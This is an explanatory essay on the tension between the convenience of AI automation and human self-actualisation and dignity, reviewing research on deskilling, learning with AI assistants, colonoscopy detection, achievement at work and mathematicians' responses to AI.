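# Convenience of automation versus human self-actualisation and dignity

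## What the 2019 roadmap says about convenience and self-actualisation

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, described a conflict between the convenience of automation and people's self-actualisation and dignity. They used "self-actualisation" to mean realising one's own life plans autonomously and thoughtfully. Dignity is the worth or standing of a person that others must respect. Automation saves time and effort by having machines do people's tasks, and it can open activities to people who lacked the training or the means for them. But people who no longer need to do a task may lose the ability to do it, and with it work that mattered to them or some of the say they had over their own lives.

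Their report is subtitled "a roadmap for research". Its five authors, Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds social research, commissioned the roadmap to inform the strategy of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which it had just founded to make data and AI work for people and society. The team reviewed more than 100 academic papers, along with policy documents and press articles, and held three workshops with at least twenty experts each.

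Companies, governments and professional bodies had by then issued many lists of ethical principles for AI, and the team thought these lists too vague to guide decisions. Principles also conflict in practice. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by four of the five team members, gives the example of a House of Lords committee which held that an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life is acceptable only if it can fully explain its decisions. Some algorithms diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but cannot meet that standard. In the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, the statement that accompanied the launch, Cave complained that the lists were to a significant degree "just postponing" the ethical debate.

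The team therefore looked for tensions, where pursuing one value through technology threatens another. They singled out four: accurate algorithmic decisions versus fair and equal treatment, personalised services versus solidarity and citizenship, using data to improve services versus privacy and control over one's own information, and using automation to make lives more convenient versus self-actualisation and dignity. They noted that the fourth had received less discussion than the conflict over privacy.

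### The fourth tension

The team sees considerable benefits in convenience. Automated tools save people time on mundane tasks, which they can then spend on something more rewarding, and empower people who used to be excluded from many activities. In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues describe the tension slightly differently, as one between making lives "more convenient and empowered" and self-actualisation. They add that automation could bring the arts, languages and science within reach of people who never had them.

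The team also describes an old fear, however, which it traces through E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* and the 2008 film *Wall-E*, that people will rely on machines until they lose their creative, intellectual and emotional capacities. Its more specific concerns are deskilling, atrophy, homogenisation and the loss of cultural diversity. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. A child who grows up with the machine and never learns the skill suffers a different harm, which is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare with. Homogenisation is the tendency of people's practices to become more alike when they all use the same tools. The team is also concerned about the displacement of workers, because a job gives people meaning and identity as well as a living.

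The 2019 roadmap describes a hypothetical all-purpose personal assistant that can translate between languages, answer any scientific question in moments and produce art or literature on request. It gives its users more access to human civilisation than anyone has had before, but they no longer need to learn these skills or refine them through practice and experiment. Over time the practices lose their variety and become rigid, leaving only a fixed set of options ranked by convenience and popularity. A culture could suffer this loss even if every user were content.

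Part of the assistant now exists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent got 98% of the answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem. Physicists still have to build the theories, choose the questions and turn them into calculations, so "any scientific question" does not yet include the work of finding well-posed questions.

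### Self-actualisation or dignity?

The roadmap varies in what it contrasts with convenience. In a list of example tensions, the contrast is with dignity, which the team takes to consist partly of skills and values that can't be quantified. In the table summarising the four tensions, it is with self-actualisation alone. The executive summary uses both terms, and the main discussion treats them together as a name for the single ideal of carrying out one's life plans autonomously and thoughtfully. The team also lists both words among the terms that need clarifying, so they would probably not dispute that the usage is loose.

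A person can lose self-actualisation while keeping his dignity, in the sense of a standing that others must respect. For example, a man might have an assistant that for ten years has planned his week, written his letters and picked the subjects he reads about, and he might go along with whatever it proposes. Nobody deceives or bullies him. His family asks before acting for him, his doctor seeks his consent, and his vote counts like anyone else's, so he has kept his dignity. But he has lost self-actualisation, because he no longer thinks through the plans he carries out.

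Evidence about self-actualisation concerns what a person can still do and decide, whereas evidence about dignity concerns how other people and institutions treat them. Whittlestone and colleagues remark that automating complex tasks in education, warfare, immigration, justice and relationships "may be offensive even if narrowly effective". This makes most sense as a point about dignity, because an asylum seeker whose claim goes to a machine may lose none of her skills and still have reason to complain about how she was treated.

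### The argument in steps

The team never sets out a formal argument for the fourth tension, but their remarks fit together as follows:

1. People form their capacities through practice, and need practice to keep them.
2. Automation removes occasions for practice.
3. Some of the capacities that fade, or never form, are ones a person needs to lead a life of their own.
4. So convenience has a cost in self-actualisation, and the people who bear it may not see it.

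Avigail Ferdman, of the Technion in Israel, has since supplied much of the missing detail. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) describes skills as developing slowly through habituation, and rarely through instruction alone. A learner makes repeated attempts, corrects mistakes, gets through disappointment, and usually has a mentor who passes on the know-how and a sense that the skill is worth having.

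She draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" for the claim about lost occasions. People retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often, so a person who leaves routine cases to a machine and handles only the exceptions will be out of practice when the exceptions arise. There is some early evidence of this. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* reports a study in which doctors became worse at finding precancerous growths during colonoscopies after three months with an AI tool for spotting them. The physics problems are another example. Chandra and colleagues observe that beginning graduate students often get exercises of just this type, because the work teaches them the literature and the techniques. The exercise is as instructive as ever, but a student can now skip it and buy the answer for a few dollars.

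Most of the dispute is about step 3. Many skills have disappeared without making anyone's life less their own. Ferdman agrees that losing the ability to hunt, weave baskets or even write code may be harmless, and that a washing machine frees people from drudgery. But she thinks the decline of a few core human capacities always matters, namely the capacities to know, create, form meaningful relationships and exert one's will. To show that their value lies in using them, she borrows an example from other philosophers, in which someone who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter gets the view but not the climber's achievement.

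This helps the argument but also narrows it. The skills in the roadmap's example are translation, looking things up and making art, and a person could give up the first two entirely and still think, love and persevere. The argument needs a further premise about scale to get from lost skills to lost capacities, and Ferdman offers one. A single automated task leaves plenty of other occasions for judgement and effort, but a general assistant is always available and can take over writing, searching, scheduling, navigation and decisions all at once, so users have little reason to look for other ways to exercise their capacities. Whether people actually stop looking is an empirical question, and her evidence on it is tentative.

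In her view, people might not notice the loss because they learn to value a capacity while acquiring it. Someone who has only ever reasoned or written at a shallow level has not learned what the deeper level is worth and so does not miss it, while the time saved is obvious the same day.

### The objection from free choice

People choose to use these tools. An adult who hands over a task has made a decision about how to live, and making such decisions is what self-actualisation is meant to be. She may spend the hours she saves on her children, her garden or a harder kind of work. If learning Portuguese isn't part of her life plan, using a machine to translate it doesn't set that plan back. The objection is stronger for people who could never have acquired the skill, since their alternative to the machine was going without. On this view, a critic who tells users they are losing something important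 is putting his own ideal of a good life in place of theirs.

Whittlestone and colleagues answer with their definition of values, which they distinguish from desires, pleasures and revealed preferences (the preferences an observer infers from what people choose or buy). They define values as goals and ideals that people endorse thoughtfully and defend to one another, and that shape how they organise their life together. One cannot infer such values from market behaviour. A hundred million subscriptions to an assistant would show that people want it, but not whether they approve, on reflection, of what it does to their lives.

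This seems right, but it shows only that people can choose a convenience and still lose something they value. Plenty of people might think hard about the matter and endorse the convenience. Ferdman goes further and questions how free the choice is. What people practise depends heavily on what their surroundings encourage, and she thinks it unrealistic to expect everyone to resist an ever-helpful tool by willpower alone. The objector can reply that if choices made in a bad environment don't count, somebody has to say which environments are bad, and that again raises the worry about imposing an ideal. The objection leaves open what people would endorse after reflection, which neither sales figures nor philosophers can settle for them.

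### Kinds of dilemma, and who should decide

Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tension, which call for different responses. In a true dilemma, the conflict is inherent in the values themselves. Their example is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. A dilemma in practice arises from the limits of current tools, time and resources. For instance, the most accurate algorithms tend to be complex and hard to explain, but researchers have begun to find methods that add transparency without losing accuracy. A false dilemma only looks like a forced choice, as when a company insists that it must sacrifice privacy but hasn't studied other ways to reach its goals.

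A dilemma in practice is hard to distinguish from a false one. The roadmap suggests more research or a delay in using the technology for both, and the difference seems to be whether anything compels people to use it now. The roadmap adds that a concrete case may combine all three kinds of dilemma.

The roadmap does not assign the fourth tension, between convenience and self-actualisation, to any one type of dilemma. It says that introducing an automating technology will sometimes be impossible without undermining certain human skills, which would be a true dilemma. In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that people might escape the trade-off by drawing a clear line between the contexts where they want automation and those where they do not. Such a line is hard to draw by task, because translating a letter from a foreign tax office, for example, is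 a chore for most people but practice for a student of the language.

Where a trade-off remains, the roadmap says the judgement to make is which kinds of skills should always stay in human hands, and therefore where to reject new automation. Governments and businesses usually make such judgements with cost-benefit analysis, which converts every gain and loss to one scale and adds them up. The roadmap accepts this analysis as one input but warns against letting it decide, because values are vague and hard to measure, the numbers can hide contested value judgements, and putting a price on a good can change how people regard it. For this tension, the data are also unbalanced. Hours saved are easy to count and already have a price in wages, but the ability to plan one's own life has no market price, so an analyst who adds up what is measurable will tend to favour automation.

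Their alternative is public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through a controversy. The aim is to give everyone affected a voice, find trade-offs compatible with people's rights, and reach decisions that are publicly defensible even when imperfect. For the fourth tension, the team would ask people which tasks they would like machines to take over, how they experience the loss of tasks they used to do, and how they would ideally work. They expect answers to differ, since an activity that one generation or culture values may mean little to another. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the word "always" in their own question. If Ferdman is right about how people come to value their capacities, citizens who have already lost a capacity, or never had it, may also be poor judges of whether it is worth keeping. This is a reason to hold such discussions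 early and to include people who still practise the skill.

Some of this work is under way. The Ada Lovelace Institute's project on AI assistants, *How can (A)I help?*, includes research on public attitudes and experiences. The institute has also concluded that the law of England and Wales gives insufficient protection against the harms such assistants are likely to cause, as quoted in *Advanced AI Assistants*, a note by the law firm Wiggin.

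## How handing tasks to AI affects skill and persistence

To test whether people lose skills when they practise less, researchers can let them work with an AI system for a while, take it away, and measure how well they do the task alone.

### Performance and learning

Someone who does well at a task with help may not have learned to do it. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a person can do during practice, from learning, a change that lasts after practice and carries over to new problems. Recalling a method from memory, noticing a mistake and working out how to fix it make practice slower and more frustrating, but they often make the learning last longer. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties. An assistant that takes over these parts of a task improves the result, but the user misses some of what they would have learned by doing them.

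Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the distinction as a change in unaided capability:

ΔK = K1 − K0

K0 is what a person can do without the tool at the start. K1 is what they can do without it after a period of use, including after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. The formula doesn't include the quality of their work with the tool, so that quality can rise a lot while ΔK stays at zero.

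*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students. The trial took place in about fifty classes at a school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Its four sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of solutions. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

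Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Random assignment makes K0 about equal across groups, so a difference in exam scores is also a difference in ΔK. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups would have scored 20 out of 100 before the sessions and that the textbook group scored 60 on the exam. A score 17% lower is about 50, so ΔK is 40 for the textbook group and 30 for the GPT Base group. On these numbers, the GPT Base students did learn, but less than they would have from a textbook. This harm differs from deskilling, which is the loss of skills people already have.

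GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but when its users took the exam on their own, they did about as well as the textbook group, with no detectable advantage. The hints seem to have prevented the harm.

### Three trials from 2026

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

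The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task within the 35-minute limit.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use:

| What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
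| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |

The contrast is striking, but the programmers chose these patterns themselves, and the best score comes from two people.

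*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people that also measured whether participants gave up. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. Everyone then did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

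The team acknowledges a flaw in this comparison. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could get those three answers from the assistant. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so weaker participants were largely dropped from the control group but kept in the AI group.

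Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people, whom they screened on three easy problems before the AI became available. This time they excluded about 12% of each group, and the gap shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and skipped 10%, while the control group solved 77% and skipped 7%. The skip rates no longer differed significantly. The gaps were larger in a reading comprehension experiment with 201 people, where the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

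The evidence on persistence is mixed. Persistence matters more to the fourth tension than skill with fractions does, because a person can live well without fractions, whereas persisting when something is hard is close to what Ferdman calls exerting one's will. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. But their participants used the AI for only ten to fifteen minutes, took the test immediately afterward, and earned nothing for a right answer. People might persist longer at something they cared about, and the effect might fade within hours.

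Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the control group could not use AI. Both groups spent about the same time. The students with access scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56%, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.

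A week later the lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students with AI access more often admitted breaking the rules of the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the estimate of that gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, though many of those tested specially designed tutors.

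### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the AI took over different work. In the fraction and programming trials, people could have the AI do the same kind of task that the researchers later tested. Contractor and Reyes mainly tested students' knowledge of a topic, while the AI could write their essay about it. Students with AI access spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they could ask for explanations of what they read. A week later, their unaided essays were, if anything, slightly better than the control group's, but writing skill takes years to build, so skipping one draft would hardly weaken it.

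The students also used AI differently. Contractor and Reyes judged that 61% of those who used it worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and that only 9% just had it do the work. In the repeat of the fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. The instructions and rewards may have encouraged this difference. The Middlebury students were told that their main task was to learn, and earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, whereas Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could.

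### Delegation and explanation

Within each of these trials, people who had the AI do the task tended to do worse afterwards than people who asked it for hints or explanations. In the repeat of the fraction experiment, those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. At Middlebury, the students who had AI do the work, probably fewer than ten, submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than the control group's.

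People who delegate to AI may already differ from those who don't, and data from Liu and colleagues suggest that this matters. The 37 people in the AI group who reported never using the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither set of people had used AI, so AI use can't explain the gap. These 37 people were probably better at fractions or more motivated, even though the three easy screening problems had shown no significant difference. Those who asked for answers could have been weaker or less motivated in ways the screening also missed.

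Random assignment would solve this problem, but Fan points out that researchers have so far randomly assigned the tool but never how people use it. The tool doesn't determine the use, since a student can read hints passively and a programmer can study a finished solution line by line. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards a particular way of using the same AI tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores, which suggests that delegation doesn't explain everything.

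In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants solve logic puzzles. Some could buy hints from a simulated AI with points they had earned, and the researchers varied how many points a hint required. People whose hints required fewer points bought about twice as many as people whose hints required more, and improved less than people who had no AI, though both differences pass only a lenient statistical test. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help tended to improve more. After accounting for that time, the number of hints they bought made no clear difference.

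These results make it likely that delegation causes much of the harm by replacing effort, but they don't prove it. More effort isn't always better. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which students who received only prompts to reflect on their work often didn't act on them, while specific advice roughly tripled the odds that students revised their work.

Evidence over longer periods is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data didn't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT came out, users with stronger signs of AI use gained less in their contest ratings, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation increase in those signs. The link was weaker and not statistically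 significant among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. However, the timing of the change in practice habits doesn't closely match the release of the AI tools, so something else may have contributed to it.

### Skills that people already have

Another question is whether experienced people lose their skills. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study that The Week reported. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes precancerous growths called adenomas. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

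*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. Once introduced, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool arrived (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations).

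Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objected that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the team's statistical adjustments missed, and that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for growths. Budzyń and colleagues themselves note that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had partly been lucky. The data also fit the interpretation of Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, that the best performers have the most to lose.

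Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced ones did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker, because the number per examination dropped by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, roughly the same proportion as the detection rate, and advanced growths tend to be larger and harder to miss. The detection rate of 25.3% for examinations done with AI after its arrival is more troubling. If the tool helps doctors find adenomas, that rate should have been above the earlier 28.4%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

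Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' detection rates without AI at a Japanese centre that put AI tools in half of its examination rooms. They followed the results from 2021 to 2023 and matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 4,712 examinations, half of them with AI. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

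The Polish study shows that detection fell after AI was introduced, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. The Japanese study covers a much longer period but only one centre, and its matching was imperfect. *Reply to Henry and East*, by the Japanese team, confirms that doctors without AI had found more invasive cancers (31 against 16) and attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. In both countries, doctors also continued to do many examinations without AI, which may have kept them in practice, so neither study shows what happens to doctors who always use it.

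### When the tool is always at hand

Yao argues that losing skills to an AI tool matters when the tool is unavailable and where it performs worst, because catching its errors takes expertise. If the tool were always available and always right, the loss would not affect the quality of its users' work. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots which suggests that the skills needed to catch errors may be the most at risk. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep the ability to fly by hand, but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

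Employers can guard against this. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call what happened there "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and focus on others. They think this reallocation is safe as long as hospitals schedule regular work with the AI off and track doctors' results with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their study to generate hypotheses, and that trials should first establish whether the effect is real.

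The argument from learning holds up better than the argument from errors as the tools improve, because some skills are steps to others. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, however good the calculator. But calculators also give us reason to be cautious about the alarm. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' problem-solving. They add that generative AI may be different because it can take over composing an argument or a text, which earlier tools left to the user, but they regard this as an open question.

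Using AI can also make people more skilled. Yao describes a study of call-centre workers who still handled chats faster when their AI assistant broke down than they had before they started using it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, seniors who had used AI did better when they later worked without it than colleagues who hadn't used it. Juniors showed no average gain, and their results were more often either good or poor.

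### Do people's essays become more alike?

The roadmap also warned of homogenisation, and here too the findings conflict. Contractor and Reyes used software to compare the meaning of essays written on the same prompt. AI access barely changed how similar the essays were, even though it greatly increased the amount of AI-written text in them. By contrast, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex while leaving its core content the same. Contractor and Reyes suggest that their open-ended prompts left room for many different answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays that people wrote with an AI model. The introductory reading given to all the Middlebury students may have mattered more, by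 making their essays similar with or without AI. In a study of short stories, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI made individual stories better but the stories as a group more alike, so each writer has a good reason to accept help that leaves readers with less variety.

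## How automation changes the meaning of work and the way into it

The roadmap team's concern about displaced workers went beyond lost wages. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four goods that people get from work besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. Excellence covers both developing a skill and what a person makes or does with it. Community means doing things with others on fairly free and equal terms. A job can provide some of these goods without the others. A gravedigger, for instance, may see that her work matters to society but have no company or recognition.

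Gheaus and Herzog accept that people can find these goods outside paid work. But most adults have little time to do so after work and family, and money can't buy these goods. They also cite Adina Schwartz's argument that people who are systematically denied meaningful work become unable to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. If she is right, a bad enough job also damages a person's self-actualisation outside work.

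### What automation takes from a job and what it adds

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 cancer specialists and other staff for a year at a North American hospital system that had begun to plan radiation treatment with AI. Planning became 15% faster, and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, however, some said they approved plans too quickly and their intuition was "rusting", and some feared becoming bystanders in their own practice. The study used interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions, so it is better evidence of how the work felt than of how much skill, if any, staff lost.

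Automation can raise or lower the recognition people get for their work. For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people in early 2024 about how AI might change their jobs. IT workers and doctors expected better working hours but a lower social image, because other people would wrongly assume AI did most of their work. Restaurant and bar staff expected no improvement in their hours but thought working with AI would raise their status. Few of the doctors and service staff had used AI at work, so these expectations were mostly guesses.

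The same team describes a study by Waardenburg of an organisation that automated its simple customer-service tasks. Employees could then concentrate on giving customers emotional support, which they found more meaningful. But the simple tasks had also given them short breaks, and without those the job felt psychologically heavy and less satisfying.

The Pissarides Review, a British research programme on work and wellbeing led by the economist Christopher Pissarides and funded by the Nuffield Foundation, surveyed about 5,000 UK employees. People who often used familiar digital tools such as laptops and messaging reported a better quality of life, while people who often worked with newer technologies such as wearable trackers, robots and AI software reported a worse one. The survey can't show that the technology caused the difference. Employers may, for example, bring in trackers mainly where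 jobs are already stressful and closely supervised.

### Who can claim the achievement?

Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even the best human player was no longer at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, think many workers could lose something similar. They assess an achievement by four factors:

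1. how valuable the result is
2. how far the person caused it, other than by luck
3. what the person put into it, such as effort, time and training
4. whether the person acted voluntarily

These factors have to be weighed together. An opera that came easily to Mozart can still be a great achievement, and so can a marathon that someone runs at gunpoint.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens the first three. A warehouse worker, for example, may follow a route planned by an algorithm instead of planning it. A mechanic who maintains the machines on a production line is like a member of a touring musician's road crew, who is necessary to the show but doesn't perform in it. People who direct machines keep more of the achievement, but few workers get such jobs. Even AlphaGo's designers didn't work out its winning moves. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an achievement gap, in which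 valuable things still get made but people can take less credit for making them.

One objection is that automation just moves the effort elsewhere. Uber drivers no longer have to find customers or plan routes, but they may drive longer hours and work harder to please passengers. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra effort adds little if it goes into something less valuable, or if low pay is the only reason for it.

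This works for the Uber driver but less well for AlphaGo's designers. They didn't find the moves, but they built a program that beat one of the best players in the world, which was valuable, difficult and no accident. Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that automation may open achievement gaps, from a strong version, that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement overall. Danaher and Nyholm's examples support the weak version. Supporting the strong version requires counting new achievements as well as lost ones. Even if the total held steady, a few engineers could gain achievements while everyone who used to do the work lost them.

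### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematics is a good test of this argument because AI can now do the part of the work that used to bring the most fame. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their field. It came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In it, the signatories accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many areas of mathematics.

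Solving problems was only ever a tool and a proxy for understanding, argue 25 Fields medallists cited in a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026). A solution to a famous problem usually meant somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, sometimes decades later, it was fit for a textbook. If companies treat problems as a benchmark and produce answers as fast as they can, this slower work may not happen. The medallists add that even a correct and original idea from an AI system needs people to develop it and connect it to the rest of mathematics.

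On Danaher and Nyholm's account, mathematicians who do this work still achieve something, since it is valuable and hard. But it won't satisfy all of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist who worries that mathematics is in jeopardy, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. Mathematicians lose the chance to be first when a machine proves a theorem before them, though they can still understand the theorem.

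Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though its proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI's results in the same way. This is a fair answer to the worry that AI proofs will be too hard to follow, but it doesn't address the worry about speed. A community that needs years to absorb one result may never catch up with a machine that produces a new one every week.

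### Does AI take the enjoyable tasks?

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found signs that automation takes over the interesting work and leaves people the drudgery, which would make it harder to welcome. They recruited 202 US workers and 197 developers online and asked them about 171 tasks from a government database of occupations. Each task was rated by at least three workers who knew it well, on 33 questions such as whether it required new ideas, made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. The developers answered only the questions about how an AI system for the task should behave.

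The team then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play the part of a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks. From these they compared 3,179 computer-based tasks that were likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that were not, using a model that in simplified form is

rating = β0 + β1 × exposure + sector + occupation + error

Exposure is 1 for an exposed task and 0 for any other, so β1 is the average difference in score between exposed and other tasks after allowing for differences between sectors and occupations. Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while other tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection.

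A task is "exposed" here if current or near-term AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot. The team measured this with an index based on AI patents and counted tasks above its 75th percentile as exposed. Exposure doesn't mean that any employer has automated the task, or that workers would enjoy it less with AI. A graphic designer, for example, might use AI to try out more layouts and like the job better.

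The larger number of tasks also adds less evidence than it seems to. GPT-4o's ratings are predictions of what workers would say, and if those predictions reflect a stereotype that creative work is happy work, collecting ten thousand of them won't correct it. On a five-point scale, the model's ratings differed from individual workers' by an average of 1.1 points, slightly more than workers differed from one another, yet the team counted gaps between the groups as meaningful from 0.1 points. Adding the model as an extra rater improved the measured agreement among raters, but adding its ratings in random order produced about three quarters as much improvement.

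The best evidence is that the human ratings alone reproduced six of the seven differences, all except creativity. So the findings on happiness and freedom have some support from real workers, at least for the 171 tasks, but the finding on creativity depends on the language model.

The survey also showed that workers wanted straightforward AI systems, while developers aimed for polite ones. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate. This matters for the objection from free choice, because an employee hasn't chosen the convenience if her firm automates the part of the job she likes.

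### The way into a trade

Many professions train people by paying them to do simple work. A junior lawyer reviews documents and a junior programmer fixes small bugs, and both learn from the seniors who correct them. Employers put up with slow work and mistakes partly because somebody has to do these tasks. If AI does them faster and more cheaply, employers lose that reason to take on juniors. They may still want experienced staff in ten years, but each can hope to hire people other firms have trained, and if every firm reasons this way, few people get trained.

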